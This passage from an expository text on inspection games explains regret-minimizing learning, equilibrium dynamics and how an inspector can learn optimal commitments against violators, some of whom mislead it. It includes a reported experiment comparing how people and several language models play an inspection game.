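With ε = 0.08, this is about 0.962N − 28.8. If 219 of the year's 365 violations are at one site, the inspector expects to catch at least 182 of them without knowing in advance which site. If the violator spreads the violations evenly, all ten sites have the same weight, the ln 10 cancels, and the inspector still expects to catch at least 35. The even lottery would catch 36.5 on average whatever the violator did. Learning therefore loses this inspector very few catches when the violations are spread evenly and gains many when the violator has habits.

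### Seeing only the checked site

That inspector finds out about every violation by the evening. Most inspectors know only what their own check found. If they found nothing, they cannot tell how much damage, if any, a violation elsewhere did.

They do not need this figure. For any given sequence of violations, the value caught and the value missed add up to the same total under every inspection plan, so the plan that catches the most value also misses the least. The inspector always knows the value of what it caught.

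The inspector still does not know what it would have caught at the other sites. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named for a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the one played. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) solves it without statistical assumptions about the payouts. Its rule, EXP3, uses multiplicative weights but divides each catch by the probability of having checked that site. If the inspector checks a site one day in twenty, each catch there counts as twenty. These adjusted counts are correct on average, but they are rare and large, so the inspector learns more slowly than if it saw the results at every site.

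Standard bounds show how much slower. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives a maximum regret of 2√(ln k/T) per day with full feedback, where k is the number of sites and T the number of days. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a bound for EXP3 that comes to √(7k ln k/T) per day. With ten sites, the bounds are:

| | Full feedback | Checked site only |
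|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret per day after one year | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Time until it falls to 0.1 | 2.5 years | 44 years |

After a year of daily checks, the second bound guarantees nothing unless one site has had more than two-thirds of the violations. The even lottery guarantees a catch rate of 1/10 from the first day. These are worst-case bounds, and the calculation with weights shows how loose the first one can be. But such a bound is not a good reason for an inspector who sees only the checked site to abandon the lottery. One compromise is to use the lottery on half the days and learn on the others, which guarantees a catch rate of at least 1/20.

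Vu, Loiseau and colleagues (2019), in *Path Planning Problems with Side Observations*, extend this kind of learning to a searcher who looks in several places each day and may only be able to move between nearby ones, like a guard on foot. With 100 locations and ten searches a day, there can be 100 quintillion routes, too many to give each its own weight. They instead put weights on the roughly 90,000 separate steps that make up the routes, such as going from location 12 to location 15 for the fourth search. The searcher builds each day's route one step at a time, with the same probabilities as if every route had its own weight.

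They also use the fact that a location's contents do not depend on when the searcher looks there, so one look provides information about many routes. For n searches a day among k locations, total regret grows roughly as √(Tn³k). Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of days, but this guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. With ten locations and three searches a day, the bound after a year is still about 0.75 per search.

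### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, an inspector with low regret earns nearly the value of the game, V, without calculating it. Whatever mixture of sites the violator used over the year, the inspector's optimal lottery would have earned at least V per day against it, so at least one site in that lottery would have earned V or more per day if checked every day. An inspector with an average regret of r therefore earned at least V − r per day. By the same argument, a violator with an average regret of s held the inspector to at most V + s.

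The frequencies with which the players used each site are also close to an equilibrium. Let A be the inspector's average earnings. No single site would have earned the inspector more than A + r on average against the violator's past choices, so a violator who randomized with those frequencies would hold the inspector to at most A + r, which is at most V + r + s. Similarly, an inspector who randomized with its past frequencies would earn at least V − r − s. If both regrets shrink towards zero, so does the distance from equilibrium.

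In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) used their analysis of this kind of learning to give a simple proof of von Neumann's theorem that zero-sum games have a value. Their analysis also provides a way to solve a game approximately, by letting two learning programs play each other and recording how often each one chooses each action.

Outside zero-sum games, low regret promises less. Hartline explains that it leads in general to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other and neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. In the running example with costly checks, however, this leaves only one possibility. An uncaught violation there gives the inspectee 4 and costs the inspector 10, a caught one costs them 6 and 3, and a visit to a complier costs the inspector 1. Let the long-run shares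 of days be:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | a | b |
| Inspectee complies | c | d |

If the inspectee has no regret about not always complying, its violations must at least have broken even, so 4b ≥ 6a. If it has no regret about not always violating, violations on the other days would not have paid, so 4d ≤ 6c. For the inspector, the same reasoning gives c ≤ 7a and d ≥ 7b, because an inspection saves 7 when there is a violation and costs 1 when there is none. Putting these together,

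d ≥ 7b ≥ 10.5a ≥ 1.5c ≥ d.

The chain starts and ends with d, so every step must be an equality. The shares are then 5%, 7.5%, 35% and 52.5%, which give the equilibrium rates of 40% inspections and 12.5% violations. On average, two learners with low regret therefore also reproduce Tsebelis's result about fines.

### What regret leaves out

Regret compares the inspector's record with what a different plan would have achieved against the same violations. It therefore ignores deterrence, since a different plan might have led to different violations.

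Suppose the inspector in the running example announces a 40% inspection rate and keeps to it, and everyone complies. The inspector loses 0.4 per day. It would have lost nothing by staying at home against the same record of compliance, so its regret stays at 0.4 per day. An inspector who plays the equilibrium without commitment has no regret but loses 1.25 per day. Trying to minimize regret would therefore lead the inspector to abandon the announced rate for a policy with larger losses.

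Arora and colleagues describe ordinary regret as comparing the player's result with what the player would have got by secretly doing something else while the opponent reacted to the player's actual moves. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's result with what a fixed plan would have achieved if the opponent had been reacting to that plan all along. In the example, never inspecting would have led to a violation every day and a loss of 10, so the inspector who keeps to 40% has no policy regret about its visits.

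Policy regret is a better goal but much harder to achieve. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent who looks only at the player's first action. If it was a particular one, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does.

They also show that learning is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m days. The player tries one plan for a block of days longer than m and treats the block's average result as a single observation. Suppose an inspector is choosing among ten inspection rates and inspectees react to the rates of the past week. By their formula, the inspector would need blocks of about 210 days, and about 21,000 years in total, to guarantee a policy regret of 0.1 per day on a scale from 0 to 1. A real inspector would probably learn far sooner, but even trying each rate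 for one block would take almost six years.

Their fixed plans also exclude strategies that react. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When both players keep ordinary regret low, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each, but have high ordinary regret. Liu and colleagues define a version of policy regret that is low for this pair. They prove that players can keep this policy regret low in general only if there are limits on how much the strategies depend on the distant past and how quickly the comparison strategy changes.

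A player who knows that the other side is learning may also do better by not learning. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) study players with low swap regret, meaning that they would have gained little or nothing by replacing one action with another every time they used it. They show that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one of two such learners would gain substantially by committing to a fixed mixed strategy instead. In the running example, the inspector would gain from committing, provided it already knows which inspection rate deters violations. This works as long as the inspectee keeps learning, because it will soon find that violations are no longer worthwhile.

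Hartline reports that an opponent can also exploit some learners with low ordinary regret, including those who use multiplicative weights, and earn more than it would by committing to a strategy, but that low swap regret prevents this. An inspector who chooses only between visiting and staying away is safe from this, because with two actions low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, but an inspector who chooses among many sites may not be.

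### Circling the equilibrium

Average play can match the equilibrium even if the players are rarely near it. When learners adjust in very small steps, multiplicative weights become the replicator equation, which biologists use to model populations in which successful types multiply. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games and its invariant measures* (2023) describes how such play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the equilibrium uses every action.

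In the running example, let x be the probability of a violation and y the probability of an inspection. If both sides learn at the same speed, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 10y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(8x − 1).

Here 4 − 10y is the inspectee's gain from violating, and 8x − 1 is the inspector's gain from inspecting. If both probabilities start at 50%, each side keeps overshooting as it reacts to the other. The violation rate cycles forever between 0.3% and 52%, and the inspection rate between 11% and 75%.

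Over a full cycle, the violation rate x still averages 12.5% and the inspection rate y averages 40%. At each moment, the logarithm of the inspector's odds of inspecting, y/(1 − y), rises at a rate of 8x − 1. The odds return to their starting value at the end of the cycle, so 8x − 1 must average zero and x must average 1/8. The same argument applied to the inspectee's odds of violating shows that y averages 40%.

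A higher fine makes these swings larger. If the inspectee's loss when caught rises from 6 to 12, the average violation rate stays at 12.5%, but the peak rises from 52% to 64% and the lowest point falls from 0.3% to 0.05%. Ishikawa and Fontanari likewise find that a very high penalty is the worst choice for a policymaker who wants to keep the peak low.

These equations describe learners who respond to each other's probabilities. Real players see only each other's actual choices, and *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that in that case play concentrates near pure strategies, where each player is almost certain to make one particular choice. An inspector who uses such a rule with a fixed step size may be nearly certain what to do on most days, and a violator who can tell which choice the inspector currently favors will do better than the averages suggest.

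Average play may also fail to converge to the equilibrium when payoffs vary regularly, for instance with the seasons, even if the equilibrium itself stays the same. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, find that this can happen in even the simplest of these games. The argument about odds suggests why. If all the stakes double in summer, the odds move twice as fast then, so the average that counts summer twice must match the equilibrium, but the ordinary average need not.

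### When the population is small

In a town of 1,000 people, a violation rate of 0.05% is half a person. At the bottom of such a cycle, chance could easily remove the last violator, which cannot happen in the equations. Penalties matter again in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model because violators can disappear by chance in this way.

In one model, citizens and inspectors learn by imitation. At each step, two randomly chosen pairs, each made up of a citizen and an inspector, play a round of the game. If the second citizen earned more than the first, the first may copy the second's choice, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Inspectors copy each other in the same way. Because players only copy choices already in use within their own group, violations never return once the last violator has switched to compliance.

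Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, running each setting 100,000 times. At the start of each run, half the citizens were violating and half the inspectors were inspecting. Violations almost always died out when the penalty was very large compared with the gain from violating. They also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain. Violations were most likely to take over the whole population at penalties in between.

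With a large penalty, the violation rate falls so close to zero during the cycle that chance ends the cycle there. With a small penalty, the violation rate stays high enough to keep inspecting worthwhile until every inspector is inspecting. Violations are then slightly unprofitable and gradually disappear.

The result for large penalties partly reflects how the model sets the speed of learning. A player copies another with a probability equal to the difference in their earnings divided by the largest difference possible in the game. Raising the penalty increases that largest difference, so inspectors copy each other more slowly even though their own payoffs have not changed, and they are still inspecting long after violations have become rare. There is no obvious reason why a heavier fine for drivers should make police officers slower to learn from their colleagues.

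The assumption that nobody experiments matters even more. If all citizens comply and no inspectors inspect, a citizen who tried a violation would gain 4 in the running example, and others would copy it. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that violators can invade this state. If even a few people occasionally tried something new, violations would return and the cycle would start again. The model therefore shows that heavy penalties can temporarily stop violations in a small population, but it gives less reason to expect that violations won't return.

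When there are very few inspectors, the penalty has no effect in the model, and the outcome depends on whether the initial violation rate is above or below the equilibrium rate, which is 12.5% in the running example. If it is above, all the inspectors inspect and violations disappear. If it is below, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so the inspectors quickly all stop and then everyone violates. Inspections don't resume, because no one is still inspecting for the others to learn from. A real agency has rules and managers that would prevent this.

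### People and language models against an adaptive inspector

Experiments can show how people learn in these games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 67 people play 150 rounds as an employee who could work or shirk, and gave the same task to several language models. The employee did well by working when the employer inspected and shirking when it did not. The human participants believed the employer was another person, but it was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would change the employee's expectations.

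Each language model received the rules, the payoffs and the results of the last ten rounds. In a second version of the task, three of the models also had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Each version had between 49 and 100 runs.

Sohail and colleagues then tested which learning model best explained the choices. Besides fictitious play, they tried reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has paid off, and influence play, which adds to fictitious play an allowance for the effect of the player's own choices on what the opponent will do next. Payoffs here are on a scale from 0 to 1, where tossing a coin would earn 0.50 on average:

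| Employee | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | 47% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 5% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | 40% | Fictitious play |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.45 | 23% | Influence play |
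| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | not given | None |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, with no statistically significant difference. All the others earned less than people. Without the instruction to predict, the three older models did worse than a coin toss. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in nearly every round, which the employer could easily exploit by inspecting more often.

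Of the available explanations, reinforcement learning fit those two best, but it still fit poorly. When Sohail and colleagues simulated players from the fitted model, the simulated DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1% for the real one. Both systems seem to have chosen one action and kept to it, so the label "reinforcement learning" does not mean that they were learning from their payoffs.

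The evidence for people is stronger, because simulated influence players matched their payoffs, how often they worked and how often they changed their choice. People who gave more weight to their own influence on the employer also earned more. Even so, they earned only about 0.05 more than they would have by tossing a coin. The employer's settings came from earlier human data and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show how well people would do against an inspector who tried harder to exploit them.

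The comparison between people and language models is also uneven, because the models could consult a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and had four seconds to choose. Runs of the same model were also nearly identical, so 50 runs are much less informative than 50 people. Sohail and colleagues collected the language-model data between 4 August and 17 September 2025, using the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models would play.

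## Learning what violators want

An inspector who announces a plan has to predict how inspectees will respond, which depends on payoffs the inspector may not know. The learning rules in the last section ignore deterrence, so the inspector cannot use them to predict the response, but can learn it by announcing different plans and observing what inspectees do under each.

### One site and one unknown number

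Suppose the inspector in the running example does not know that an uncaught violation earns the inspectee 4. It needs only one number, the inspection rate at which violations stop. It can find this by binary search, which halves the range of possible rates with each announcement:

| Announced rate | Response | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Complies | 0.50 |
| 25% | Violates | 8.25 |
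| 37.5% | Violates | 7.38 |
| 43.8% | Complies | 0.44 |
| 40.6% | Complies | 0.41 |
| 39.1% | Violates | 7.27 |
| 39.8% | Violates | 7.21 |

The threshold must now lie between 39.8% and 40.6%, so the inspector can announce 40.6% from now on. This assumes that the inspectee always does what is best for it on that occasion, and that the inspector eventually learns of violations that happen when it does not visit. If only visits reveal violations, the inspector has to keep each rate until the first visit at that rate, which takes four occasions on average when the rate is 25%.

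The search's seven announcements lose 31.4 in total, while an inspector who announced 50% every time would have lost 3.5. The lower rate that the search finds reduces the loss by only 0.09 per occasion, so it takes nearly 300 further occasions to make up the difference. A cautious search does better because it rarely announces a rate that is too low. An inspector who starts at 50% and lowers the rate by one point each time sees a single violation, at 39%, and makes up the extra loss in about 60 further occasions.

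### Several sites

With two sites and one check, the inspector can vary the probability x of checking the first site. The violator chooses the first site when x is small and the second when x is large. If a caught violator gains nothing but faces no further penalty, a switch at x = 2/3 means the first site is worth twice as much to the violator as the second.

With more choices, the possible plans form a space with many dimensions, and the violator's responses divide it into regions, one for each response. The boundaries are flat because the violator's expected payoff from any action is an average weighted by the plan's probabilities. Within a region, the inspector's expected payoff is also such an average, so the best plan there is at a corner. Once the inspector knows the boundaries, it can find the best plan to announce by linear programming.

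Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, showed how a leader can find the boundaries. The leader announces random plans until it has seen every response. It then keeps a rough outline of each region, which at first covers the whole space, and looks for a plan inside two outlines. The response to this plan shows that at least one outline is wrong there. A binary search between this plan and a plan known to belong to the wrongly outlined region finds a point on a new boundary. A few more binary searches near that point determine the whole boundary, and the leader repeats the process until no outlines overlap.

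This method has two weaknesses. If a response occurs in only a millionth of the space, the leader needs about a million random plans to see it. The number of announcements also grows with the number of pure strategies, which can number in the trillions.

*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) instead describes a plan by each site's chance of being checked, so 100 sites require only 100 numbers. Its method also doesn't need the boundaries. To find the best plan that leads the violator to a particular site, the inspector takes a random walk through the space of plans, announcing each plan it reaches and staying within those that lead the violator to that site. As the walk goes on, it increasingly favors plans that are better for the inspector.

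Each walk needs a starting plan that already leads the violator to the right site, and finding one by random guessing could take exponentially long. The inspector therefore leaves every site unchecked until a violation occurs there. In the earlier example, the inspector has one check, and the four sites are worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 to both players. With no checks, the violator goes to the site worth 10. The inspector then checks that site every time, and the violator moves to the site worth 5. The best plan for these two sites checks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves the violator 3.33 at either. The violator still prefers them to the other two sites, so the search ends without the inspector needing to learn what those are worth.

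For n sites, the number of announcements in this 2009 method grows roughly as n^6.5. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) reduces the growth to n³, which means about 3,000 times fewer announcements for ten sites if the constants are similar. Both methods are efficient only if the plans that lead to each response are not too rare. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes games in which both fail.

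Learning may also not be worthwhile, because the inspector learns from real violations. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), gives an example with two sites and one check. Suppose the inspector loses 1,000 from an undetected violation at the first site and 1 from one at the second. The violator is equally likely to value the first site twice as much as the second or to value both the same. If the inspector checks the first site two-thirds of the time, either type of violator goes to the second site, and the inspector loses 0.67 per occasion on average. Knowing that the violator valued both sites equally would cut this to 0.5. But to find out, the inspector has to check the first site less often, and a violator who prefers that site will then attack it, causing an expected loss of at least 333. The test is worthwhile only if at least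 about 2,000 more occasions will follow.

For this reason, Blum and colleagues' 2014 paper accepts that learning from responses may be questionable against terrorists, but considers it reasonable against smugglers.

### Violators who change

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study an inspector, such as a customs officer, who faces a different violator in each round. The inspector knows the payoffs of k possible types but not which type will come next, and an adversary may have chosen the order. The inspector aims for low regret compared with the best fixed plan. Like policy regret, this comparison accounts for how each violator would have responded to that plan.

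The inspector can choose from infinitely many plans but needs to consider only a few. In the earlier example with two kinds of inspectee, who gain 4 and 9 from an uncaught violation, the thresholds are 40% and 60%. A rate between them deters nobody whom 40% does not deter, and a rate above 60% adds visits that deter nobody else. Only 40% and 60% are therefore worth announcing, whatever the order of inspectees. For several sites, Balcan and colleagues overlay the regions for all the types, which divides the plans into cells. Each type responds the same way to every plan within a cell, so the best plan for any sequence of violators is at or very close to a corner of some cell.

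The inspector then runs a rule such as multiplicative weights on the corners. It has to draw one corner and announce it, rather than announce the average. If it tosses a coin between 40% and 60% and announces the result, an inspectee who gains 9 violates half the time, and the inspector loses 3.9 on average. Announcing 50% would make the same inspectee always violate, raising the loss to 6.5.

The number of corners is exponential in the number of sites, but regret depends only on its logarithm. When the inspector learns each violator's type afterwards, total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to

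√(T n² k log(nk)).

When the inspector sees only which site the violator chose, the bound is proportional to T^(2/3) nk (log nk)^(1/3). The inspector divides time into blocks and occasionally announces a plan just to learn from the response. It does not have to try every corner, because the payoff of any plan depends only on how often each type of violator appears. Trying k well-chosen plans is enough to estimate the payoff of every plan.

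Violators also need time to notice a new plan. Balcan and colleagues point out that when the inspector learns the types, it can use a rule that keeps each plan for a long time, on the order of √T rounds.

In *Learning in Auctions*, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) improved the first bound with a method they had developed for bidders. In each round, the inspector adds a random number of imaginary past appearances of each type to its record, and announces the plan that would have done best against the padded record. With k types and T rounds, regret is at most 2√(k/T) per round, however many sites there are. For ten sites and five types, this bound falls to 0.1 after 2,000 rounds, while the bound from Balcan and colleagues takes about 196,000 rounds, ignoring any constant factor.

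The improved method still has to find the best plan against a known mixture of types in every round, which is hard in general. Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, combine the method with DOBSS, an exact solver of the kind used to make the schedules at Los Angeles airport.

### Types the inspector does not know

Balcan and colleagues also prove that low regret is impossible if the violators can be of any type. In their example, the inspector has one check for three sites and loses 1 if the violator attacks either outer site. Each violator attacks the harmless middle site only if the probability of checking the first site falls in a certain interval. Each new violator's interval is a randomly chosen half of the previous violator's. The inspector guesses the correct half only half the time, so it loses T/2 on average over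 T violators. But one probability lies in all the intervals, and an inspector who had announced it every time would have lost nothing.

That proof relies on a new type in every round. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, consider a fixed number of types, drawn independently in each round from a fixed distribution. The leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies. If the leader sees only the follower's action and each payoff takes L bits to write down, then for every algorithm there is a game in which regret after about 2^(2L) rounds is still proportional to the number of rounds. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about 18 quintillion rounds, more than any inspector will play. The theorem does not rule out low regret in a given game over even longer play.

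With one violator, a binary search needs only about L announcements, because each response shows on which side of the boundary the plan lies. With several types, the changes can cancel out. One type may switch from site A to site B at the same inspection plan where another switches from B to A, and an inspector who sees only the sites notices no difference. In the games that Bollini and colleagues construct, the leader earns something only within one tiny region of plans, and what it sees outside that region doesn't depend on where the region is, so it can only try one place after another.

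If the leader learns the follower's type after each round, regret over T rounds grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm works in stages. In each stage it estimates how common the types are, ignores the rarest, and finds the response regions of the others. It then discards the plans that are clearly worse than the best and repeats the process with half the tolerance. The leader must learn each follower's type but does not need to know its payoffs. A tax authority learns the type if it eventually discovers which company underreported, but a customs service that finds only an empty crate does not.

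Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, let the payoffs depend on circumstances that both players see beforehand, such as the weather or the cargo on a flight. Even if the leader knows every type's payoffs, low regret is impossible when an adversary chooses both the circumstances and the types, because the adversary can make the next type depend on the circumstances through a rule that the leader has not yet worked out. Low regret is possible if either the circumstances or the types are random.

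Violators can also differ in how much they attempt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, allow the number of attackers, their types and the number of sites each one attacks to change from round to round. An adversary can base these choices on past play, but not on the defender's next random draw. The best defense depends on how many sites a violator attacks. In the example with four sites and one check, checking probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 are best against a violator who attacks one site. Against a violator who attacks all four, the defender loses 9.67 on average with this plan, but 8 by always checking the most valuable site.

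Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every type, so their result does not conflict with that of Bollini and colleagues. Under this assumption, their method's regret grows as √T even when the defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks in a round, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. To cut regret per round to a tenth, their method needs 100 times as many rounds, while the earlier method, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), needs 1,000 times as many.

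### Violators who mislead the inspector

All these methods assume that each violator responds to the current announcement by maximizing its immediate payoff. Letchford and colleagues assume either a new follower in every round or one that ignores the future, to keep the follower from misleading the leader.

An inspectee that is still learning can mislead the inspector without meaning to. Suppose an inspectee in the running example judges the risk by the average inspection rate so far. After 100 occasions at 25%, the inspector announces 50%. The average does not reach 40% for another 150 occasions, and until then the inspectee keeps violating, so the inspector may wrongly conclude that 50% is too low to deter it. Each test may have to run long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to learn the best commitment against such a learner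 can grow exponentially with the number of tests. Against learners who adapt well to recent changes, the growth is only polynomial.

A patient inspectee can also deliberately mislead the inspector. In the binary search, it could comply at 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, although it would gain from violating at any rate below 40%. After seven announcements, the inspector would conclude that a rate of 0.8% is enough to deter violations. The inspectee would have given up about 19 by complying, which it would recover in five violations.

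That inspectee reveals the deception as soon as it violates, but some deceptions are never discovered. In the earlier security game, the two best sites are worth 10 and 5 to the violator, and the inspector loses 20 and 5 from violations there. The inspector's best announcement sends the violator to the second site, where the violator gains about 3.33 and the inspector loses the same amount.

Now suppose that the inspector has to learn the violator's values, and the violator acts as though the first site were worth almost 20. It keeps going there until the inspector checks that site almost 80% of the time, although it would gain more at the second site once the rate passes 67%. The inspector concludes that it must check the first site 80% of the time to move the violator to the second, and does so. The violator then gains 4 at the second site instead of 3.33, and the inspector loses 4. The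 violator no longer has to pretend, because at 80% it does prefer the second site.

In this example, the deception makes the inspector's learning useless. An inspector who knew nothing about the violator could check the sites with probabilities of 80% and 20% and lose at most 4 on average, since 20 × 0.2 and 5 × 0.8 are both 4. This guarantee also limits how much harm a deception can do. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a computer can quickly find the follower's best false payoffs in any finite game of this kind. The follower can also choose them so that the leader has only one best plan, while giving up an arbitrarily small part of its own payoff.

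The leader can prepare for this. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a leader who knows that a follower may consistently imitate another type, and who decides in advance how to treat each type it might seem to face. Suppose the inspector knows that the first site is worth either 10 or 20 to the violator. If the violator's responses suggest 20, the inspector can check the first site slightly less than 80% of the time, instead of slightly more. A violator who values the site at 20 then attacks it, and the inspector loses barely more than 4. An impostor, who values it at 10, would have to attack it too, because attacking the second site would reveal the deception. It would gain only about 2, so it does better by being honest and getting 3.33. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) also proposes remedies for manipulation in security games.

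### When the committed payoff is still within reach

A violator who deceives the inspector gives up something now for a later gain, so deception is less attractive to an impatient violator, especially if the inspector reacts slowly. Suppose an inspectee in the running example values each occasion at 90% of the one before, and the inspector waits 50 occasions before it uses any response to change its rate. The inspectee can never gain more than 4 per occasion, so its future gains from a lie are worth at most 4 × 0.9^50/0.1, or about 0.2, when it tells the lie. It will therefore respond honestly unless its immediate loss from lying is smaller than this. That happens only at rates within about two points of 40%, so an inspector who announces 43% will get an honest response.

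Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this idea into a general method. They reduce learning from patient agents to learning from short-sighted ones who respond almost optimally, and design algorithms that tolerate the small errors. For a security game with n targets, their method needs only about n announcements. But the inspector has to wait longer when the agent is more patient, and an agent who values the future as much as the present has no reason to be honest, however long the wait.

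In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study two equally patient players. Each chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the pair must be in equilibrium, so neither player would gain by switching to another algorithm. If one player knows the game, there is always an equilibrium in which it earns what it could get by committing to a strategy. But the researchers construct a set of possible games in which no such equilibrium gives the uninformed player its own committed payoff on average. In some equilibria, the uninformed player never learns enough about the game. In others it could learn enough, but if it used that knowledge to claim the committed payoff, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that prevented the learning.

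They argue that earlier positive results depended on one player not being fully rational. Their own negative result shows only that the uninformed player must fail in some games. If both players are uncertain, even the player who starts with less information may earn its committed payoff, because the structure of the games may let it learn faster.

The inspector is also in a stronger position if it can commit to a whole learning rule, not just to today's inspection rate. In the running example, it could start at 0%, raise the rate by five points after every violation, and promise never to lower it. A violation is then profitable for the inspectee only while the rate is below 40%. Because the rate never falls, the inspectee can't gain better opportunities later by complying at a low rate or by violating at a loss. Even a perfectly patient inspectee therefore has at most eight profitable violations,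 at rates from 0% to 35%. The inspector loses about 70 in total from these, which adds less than 0.01 to its average loss of 0.4 over 10,000 occasions.

The cautious search that lowered the rate from 50% works better against a short-sighted inspectee, but a patient one could comply while the rate fell and then violate. The rising rule avoids this, but it works less well if only visits reveal violations. At a rate of 5%, an inspectee could violate 20 times on average before the inspector noticed, and at 0% the inspector would never notice, so the rule would have to start above 0%. If violations later became less profitable, the rule would also keep the inspector making more visits than it needed.
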